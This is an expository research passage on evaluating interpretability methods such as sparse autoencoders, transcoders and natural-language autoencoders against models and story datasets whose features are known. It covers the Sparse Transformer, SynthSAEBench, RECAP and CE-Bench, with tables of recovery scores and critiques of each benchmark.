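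## Testing interpretability methods on models whose units are known

Researchers can't directly check whether a method has recovered an ordinary model's features, because they don't know what those features are. They rely instead on indirect measures such as reconstruction error and AutoInterp scores, even though SAEs with partly random weights can do well on both.

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) describes two ways to make a model with a known explanation: compiling a simple program into a transformer's weights, or training a model to follow an explanation chosen in advance. The benchmark SynthSAEBench uses no model. It generates activation vectors by adding up invented feature directions, so the correct directions are known exactly but have no meaning. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, who built it, call it a lower-bound test, because an SAE that fails when features are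 directions by construction is unlikely to work on a language model. Passing is weaker evidence, since a real model's features may not be organised the way the benchmark assumes.

Korznikov and colleagues built their Sparse Transformer (ST) partly so that interpretability methods could be tested on a language model whose units are known. Each MLP output in the ST is a sum of at most eight neurons' output vectors, and SAEs and transcoders are trained to approximate an MLP's output as this kind of sum. The neurons' output vectors are columns of a weight matrix, so a researcher can train a dictionary without using them and then check how many of them the dictionary contains.

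### Recovering 8,192 known vectors

Korznikov and colleagues compared an SAE with a transcoder on the ST's middle layer, which they expected to contain richer features than the early or late layers. Both had to reproduce the MLP's output using 8,192 latents with eight active per token, the same numbers as in the layer itself.

They measured recovery by mean-max cosine similarity (MMCS). For each true vector *u<sub>i</sub>*, they found the learned direction *r<sub>j</sub>* closest to it, and then averaged over all *N* true vectors:

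MMCS = (1/*N*) Σ<sub>*i*</sub> max<sub>*j*</sub> cos(*u<sub>i</sub>*, *r<sub>j</sub>*).

Suppose the true vectors for "hungry", "loud noise" and "sorry" are (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and a method has learned three latents:

| Latent | Direction | Cosine with "hungry" | With "loud noise" | With "sorry" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0.8, 0.6, 0) | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0 |
| B | (0, 0, 1) | 0 | 0 | 1 |
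| C | (0, 0.28, 0.96) | 0 | 0.28 | 0.96 |
| Best match | | 0.8 | 0.6 | 1 |

The MMCS is (0.8 + 0.6 + 1)/3 = 0.8. This score is generous because latent A, which mixes two features, counts as a match for both, and latent C, which is nearly a copy of B, does not lower the score. SynthSAEBench instead pairs each latent with at most one true vector. Under that rule, "loud noise" is paired with latent C instead of A, and the average falls to 0.69.

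On the ST, the transcoder's output directions had an MMCS of 0.709 with the true output vectors, compared with 0.465 for the SAE's. The transcoder's reconstruction error, normalised for the size of the output, was also lower, at 0.010 compared with 0.038. Korznikov and colleagues then changed the sparsity settings and trained each version from three random starts:

| Sparsity setting | SAE error | Transcoder error | SAE recovery | Transcoder recovery |
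|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK, 8 active | 0.036 | 0.009 | 0.464 | 0.709 |
| TopK, 4 active | 0.068 | 0.024 | 0.378 | 0.661 |
| TopK, 16 active | 0.025 | 0.007 | 0.469 | 0.720 |
| BatchTopK, 8 active | 0.045 | 0.010 | 0.411 | 0.701 |
| Matryoshka, 8 active | 0.053 | 0.036 | 0.365 | 0.559 |

The transcoder did best in every comparison, and the scores hardly varied between random starts. But all the runs used the same layer of the same ST, so they don't show how much the result would vary between models.

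A cosine of 0.709 corresponds to an angle of 45 degrees, so even the better method was far from recovering the weights exactly. By chance, the best match among 8,192 random directions in 256 dimensions typically has a cosine of a little under 0.25. The chance level is probably higher for trained weights, which favour some directions over others. If each neuron were recovered either perfectly or only as well as by random directions, the averages would mean that the transcoder found about 60 percent of the neurons and the SAE about 30 percent.

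The transcoder's input vectors matched the neurons' true input vectors less well, with an MMCS of 0.564. The transcoder therefore learned what the neurons write to the residual stream better than what makes them fire. This matters because researchers usually label a latent from the passages that make it fire.

Reconstruction error did not reliably predict recovery. The Matryoshka transcoder and the TopK SAE with eight active latents had the same error, 0.036, but the transcoder's recovery score was 0.559 and the SAE's was 0.464. The transcoder's advantage therefore doesn't come only from fitting the output more accurately.

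Matryoshka training gave the worst recovery for both methods, although Matryoshka SAEs matched the known features best in SynthSAEBench. The two benchmarks differ in ways that could explain this. About two-thirds of SynthSAEBench's 16,384 features belong to hierarchies, which the Matryoshka design is meant to handle, and its standard SAE has only 4,096 latents. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso chose a small dictionary because they expect a real model to have more features than any SAE has latents. Korznikov and colleagues gave their dictionaries exactly as many latents as the layer has neurons, but nobody could match a dictionary's size to the number of features in an ordinary model. A method's ranking on either benchmark may not carry over to models organised differently.

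### Whether the contest favours transcoders

A transcoder has nearly the same structure as the layer it imitates. Both multiply the input by a matrix, apply a ReLU, keep the largest values and add up output vectors. With eight active latents, a transcoder could copy the layer's weights and have no error, so it may have outperformed the other methods because of this similarity.

Korznikov and colleagues reply that the ST suits the SAE just as well. Every output is a sum of at most eight vectors from a fixed list, as an SAE assumes, and the SAE's decoder could contain exactly those vectors. The SAE also receives the vector it has to produce, while the transcoder has to learn a nonlinear function. They add that the transcoder still outperforms the SAE with 4 or 16 active latents, or with BatchTopK or Matryoshka training, when it no longer has the same form as the layer. In their view, the SAE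 can reach a low error with directions that are geometrically convenient but that the model doesn't use, while the transcoder has to reproduce the layer's behaviour, which rules out many of these directions.

The reply about the SAE covers its decoder but not its encoder. Even with the right decoder, the encoder must identify which eight of 8,192 overlapping vectors went into the output, using only the output and one linear step. The earlier example of three features in two dimensions showed that this can be impossible. The transcoder instead receives the MLP's input, from which the layer itself selects its neurons in one step. Some of the SAE's deficit may therefore come from a weak encoder. One could test this by fixing the decoder at the true vectors, training only the encoder, and seeing how low the error gets.

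The changes in sparsity are a better argument, especially since allowing 16 active latents, twice the true number, slightly improved recovery. But every version of the transcoder still adds up the outputs of 8,192 ReLU units, as the layer does. The checks show that the transcoder doesn't need exactly the same rule for choosing active units, but not how well it would do on a layer whose features are not its neurons.

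Evidence suggests that this difference matters. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) examined 13 published transcoders for ordinary models and found many latents that nearly duplicate a single MLP neuron, with a similar input vector, output vector and pattern of activity. In late layers of Gemma models with 1 to 27 billion parameters, these near-duplicates made up 6 to 37 percent of the latents but 58 to 83 percent of all latent activity.

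The copies also appear to be the part of a transcoder that reflects the original layer. Shabalin and Piotrowski compared the Jacobians of the transcoder and the MLP, which are matrices of derivatives that describe how each responds to small changes in its input. The similarity was about 0.3 for both the whole transcoder and the copies alone, but only 0.05 for all the other latents. In most of the sizes they tried, most of the latents that recurred across different random starts were copies. In their TopK transcoders, the other latents tended to stay fairly close to their random starting directions.

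In the ST, a transcoder that copies neurons gets a perfect score because the neurons are the units it is supposed to find. In an ordinary model, copying would return the same neurons that researchers were trying to avoid. The comparison is therefore good evidence that transcoders find a layer's own units better than SAEs do, but weaker evidence that they find features in superposition. Shabalin and Piotrowski conclude instead that neurons are a better basis for interpretability than researchers have assumed. They also describe a transcoder that did more than copy neurons. Gemma 3 4B represented the colour red with three polysemantic neurons, and some transcoder latents combined two to four neurons into a unit that responded only to red.

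### Latents with no counterpart in the model

A transcoder can also learn a mechanism that the original model doesn't use. In the informal note *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, Olah (2025) trained transcoders to imitate a layer that computes the absolute value of each input. The layer uses two neurons per input, since |*x*| = ReLU(*x*) + ReLU(−*x*). A transcoder trained on varied data learned almost exactly these neurons.

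Olah then made one input appear 5 percent of the time. The transcoder developed a latent that recognised this input and produced the whole answer for it, although the layer treats the input like any other. The sparsity penalty encourages this because one latent can replace three. The transcoder's predictions remain accurate on the training data, but someone reading it would conclude that the model had memorised an example it had not. Adding a penalty for differences between the transcoder's Jacobian and the layer's removed the latent in this toy problem.

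This risk should be higher than usual in story models, because their training text is so repetitive that a transcoder may well learn separate latents for stock phrases, whether or not the model has separate units for them. In the ST, a latent without a corresponding unit would have no close match among the 8,192 neurons, so searching for the closest neuron to each latent would reveal it. MMCS would miss it because it starts from each true vector and ignores latents that match nothing.

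Korznikov and colleagues suggest that other methods that imitate a computation, such as crosscoders, may also recover a model's features more reliably. But *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* found that, in a toy model that computes logical functions, cross-layer transcoders turned circuits with several steps into sums of one-step circuits, and that common sparsity penalties encourage this. It can happen because a latent that reads from one layer of the model can write directly to the outputs of several later ones. If a model first detects that A and B are both present, and a later layer combines that result with C, the transcoder can use a single early latent for A, B and C together and write the answer straight to the later layer. The transcoder then matches the model's behaviour but gets the steps wrong. A test on a single ST layer can't detect this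 error, but the ST has five layers with known neurons, so a researcher could extend the test across layers.

### Whether the neurons are the right answer

Korznikov and colleagues call the ST's neurons an "operational ground truth" in two senses. The structure is certain because it is known by construction. Whether the neurons have clear meanings is less certain, and they tested this separately. An ordinary MLP's output is also an exact sum of its neurons' output vectors, but few researchers would treat those neurons as the correct features. The ST's neurons are better candidates because so few are active at once and most seem to have clear meanings.

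The evidence for readability is mainly the AutoInterp score of 0.866, along with 20 neurons that the team described by hand. If every description were either perfect or useless, that score would mean that 73 percent of the neurons had a perfect one. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, an earlier paper that the same three researchers co-wrote, showed that SAEs held near random directions score almost as well on AutoInterp as normal ones. That criticism applies less to the ST, because its neurons are certainly part of the model, whereas an SAE's latents may not correspond to anything in it. But a high score doesn't establish that each neuron is one whole feature.

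The ST's design could produce the same gaps found in an SAE's features. If only eight neurons can fire, the model frees one of those slots when its "Lily" neuron also conveys "female" and the general "female" neuron stays off. This is feature absorption in the model itself. An SAE that learned a clean "female" direction would then score lower for not matching the ST's neurons. Nobody has checked how often those neurons have such gaps.

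A control with random weights would help to separate the two senses of ground truth. *Markovian Circuit Tracing* (2026) shows why such controls are still needed when the correct answers are known. It trained transformers on artificial sequences for which the best possible predictions are known, and the models came within about 0.02 of the lowest achievable loss. Linear probes on the models' activations recovered the ideal predictor's beliefs, explaining 78 to 93 percent of their variation. But probes on an untrained transformer did about as well, so the result gave no evidence that training had created these representations.

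In an untrained ST, each MLP output is still a sum of at most eight known vectors, but the neurons have no learned meaning. If a transcoder recovered those vectors as well as in a trained ST, the comparison would measure how well a method copies a sparse layer, regardless of what the layer has learned. That would still be useful to know, but calling it "feature recovery" would be inaccurate.

### Compressing a sparse layer into a dense one

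According to the superposition hypothesis, an ordinary layer behaves like a compressed version of a much wider layer in which each neuron has one meaning. Korznikov and colleagues created such a compression by training a dense MLP with 1,024 neurons to reproduce the outputs of the ST's 8,192-neuron MLP from the same middle layer. The small MLP had no limit on how many neurons could be active. After 50,000 training steps, its normalised error was 0.078, about twice the SAE's.

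To match each sparse neuron to dense neurons, the researchers averaged every dense neuron's activity over the tokens on which that sparse neuron fired, then scaled the averages to add up to one. About 20 dense neurons accounted for 80 percent of a typical sparse neuron's total. In the other direction, about 150 sparse neurons accounted for 80 percent of a typical dense neuron's total. A random baseline did not show the same concentration.

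The important result here is the 20 main partners per sparse neuron, because the figure of 150 roughly follows from it and the sizes of the two layers. If each of the 8,192 sparse neurons has 20 main partners, there are about 164,000 links, or 160 for each of the 1,024 dense neurons. The averages are also an imprecise measure of what each sparse neuron causes, because up to seven others fire on the same token and contribute to the dense activity.

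Korznikov and colleagues illustrate the mixture with dense neuron 310. The four sparse neurons that contribute most to it have unrelated jobs:

| Fires on | Promotes |
|---|---|
| "own" | parts of the body |
| "they" | verbs |
| "together" | "again" and "in" |
| "upon" | expressions of time |

Someone who looked only at this dense neuron's strongest activations would probably describe one of these jobs and miss the rest.

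They also report that sparse neurons that often fire together share more of their dense neurons. The distance between two neurons' sets of shares, where 0 means identical, averaged 0.29 for pairs that fire together far more often than chance and 0.44 for pairs that fire together less often than chance. They compare this to absorption in SAEs. But part of the difference comes from the measure itself, because two sparse neurons that always fired on the same tokens would have identical averages however the dense layer stored them.

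The test of the weights is more informative. For each dense neuron, Korznikov and colleagues averaged the sparse neurons' vectors, weighted by their shares, and compared the result with the dense neuron's actual vector. The cosine similarity was typically about 0.60 for both input and output vectors, compared with 0.15 when they shuffled the pairings. They conclude that a polysemantic neuron's weights are a linear combination of the features it encodes. Almost any vector in 256 dimensions is a combination of 8,192 others, so the notable result is that shares calculated only from activity predict the weights much better than chance. A cosine of 0.60 accounts for only 36 percent of a vector's squared length, so most of a typical dense neuron's weight vector remains unexplained.

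The experiment shows that compressing a layer that computes something learned from language can produce superposition, and what the resulting neurons look like. It doesn't show that ordinary models are compressed versions of sparse ones. The dense layer is a compressed version because the researchers trained it to imitate a sparse layer. An ordinary model learns from text, with no sparse layer to copy, and its computation might never have been divided into one neuron's worth for each concept.

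The released models allow a closer comparison because they include an ordinary story model that reaches the same loss as the ST and has 1,024 neurons per layer, the same number as the distilled model. If its neurons have AutoInterp scores similar to the distilled model's and mix concepts in a similar way, that would be some evidence that compression is a good model of how polysemantic neurons normally arise.

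The distilled layer could also provide a harder test of recovery. Its neurons are mixtures of sparse neurons, and all 8,192 of those sparse neurons are known. A transcoder that only copies the layer's neurons would reproduce the mixtures, while one that undoes superposition should recover the sparse neurons. Some sparse neurons may have been lost in compression, since the distilled layer has some error, but comparing an SAE and a transcoder on it would test them on the problem researchers use them to solve.

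### Explanations of activations, checked against template stories

With the ST, researchers can check a method against known weights. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) tests a different kind of method, the natural-language autoencoder, on stories whose facts are known. One language model, the verbalizer, describes an activation in words, and another, the reconstructor, tries to rebuild the activation from the description. Developers treat a good reconstruction as a sign that the description is faithful, but this measure does not penalize a false statement that leaves the reconstruction unchanged.

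With ordinary text, it is hard to know which statements about an activation are true. Dingeto therefore trained transformers with eight layers and a width of 256 on 120,000 stories made by filling in a template with random choices. The verbalizer describes the activation after the fourth layer, at a fixed point in the story. The position of each fact relative to that point determines whether the activation can contain it:

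| Fact | Options | Where it appears | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name | 20 | before the point and again after it | retained |
| Place, object | 12 each | only before it | faded |
| Activity, ending | 8 each | only after it | absent |

Keeping the name is useful because the model will need it again. The place and the object have no further use and may fade from the activation. The activation cannot contain the activity or the ending, because the model uses only earlier text and the template chooses both at random. These two facts are the strongest part of the answer key, because any confident statement about them must be a guess. For the other facts, the story's contents are known, but Dingeto has to use probes to estimate how much of them the activation retains.

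To find out which statements the reconstruction depends on, Dingeto changes one at a time and measures how far the reconstruction score falls. In one story, Mia is in a forest with a compass, and later juggles and finds a bead. The explanation got a score of 0.94, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance:

| Statement | True? | Fall in score when changed |
|---|---|---|
| Mia | yes | 0.01 |
| at the market | no | 0.10 |
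| carrying a mirror | no | 0.11 |
| goes on to paint | no | 0.14 |
| finds a shell | no | 0.00 |

Four of the five statements are false, and the reconstruction depends on three of the false ones. Dingeto calls those three private codes. The verbalizer and reconstructor were trained together, so "market" can come to stand for a property of the activation unrelated to markets. The "paint" statement works as a code even though it is about a fact that the activation cannot contain.

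Codes appeared in all five standard training runs, across this template and a second one about a marketplace. Dingeto confirmed that they were private by using a reconstructor that had not trained with the verbalizer. For the facts affected by codes, the share of statements the reconstruction depended on fell from 53–89 percent to 8–23 percent, while dependence on true statements remained. Swapping the reconstructor is a practical test for models without an answer key because it requires no knowledge of the facts.

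Dingeto's remedy, RECAP, changes the story model instead of the verbalizer. While the model trains, linear classifiers have to predict chosen facts from the activation, which pushes the model to keep those facts readable. The model's loss rose by only 0.001. New probes could then read the chosen facts perfectly, new verbalizers stated them correctly almost every time, and private codes no longer appeared.

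In one run on 400 new stories, the verbalizer for the standard model made 1,200 statements about names, places and objects, of which 733 were false. With RECAP, none were false. But of 800 statements about activities and endings, 706 were still false with RECAP, compared with 698 for the standard model. Random guessing among eight options would give about 700 false statements. The verbalizer's false statements about later events were still worded as confidently as its true ones, although changing them hardly affected the reconstruction.

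RECAP also makes the model easier to explain by fixing in advance what it should store. The method shows that a fact is present but not that the model uses it, and Dingeto reports that altering the activation barely changed the model's behaviour. This differs from the kind of faithfulness that circuit researchers want.

The basic weakness extends beyond templates. A published verbalizer of Qwen 2.5 7B, an ordinary language model, produced explanations of web text that scored 0.84, but Dingeto could detect that the score depended on only about 2 percent of their specific statements. That is a lower bound because the test misses some statements that matter. The cause seems to differ, since most of the missing details were not in the activation at all, and the general topic was enough for a good score. RECAP carried over only partly to Pythia-160M. It raised the share of true statements about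 the chosen words from 6 to 44 percent, but a probe was still more accurate than the verbalizer.

### Contrasting stories as a test for SAEs

Another benchmark uses synthetic stories as test material for larger models. For *CE-Bench*, Gulko, Peng and Kumar (2025) had GPT-4.1 write 5,000 pairs of stories about 1,000 familiar subjects, each pair presenting the same subject in contrasting ways. They ran the stories through Gemma 2 2B and averaged each SAE latent's activation over each story. An SAE scores well if some latent's average differs strongly between the two stories, and if some latent responds to the pair very differently than to other subjects. A penalty lowers the score when many latents are active.

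The method doesn't use a language model as a judge, so it gives the same result every time. Gulko and colleagues compared its ranking of SAEs with that of SAEBench, an established set of tests. For pairs of SAEs, the two rankings agreed on which was more interpretable 77 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The researchers chose the size of the penalty to maximise this agreement, so it might be lower on other SAEs.

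Gulko and colleagues call the SAEBench scores ground truth, but those scores come from a language model that judges descriptions of latents. CE-Bench is therefore a cheaper approximation of AutoInterp, not a test against independently known features in Gemma. It is also unclear whether an SAE with partly random weights would score poorly, because the score depends on the single most responsive latent, and among 65,000 latents, one may separate almost any two stories by chance. This could partly explain why wider SAEs scored higher.
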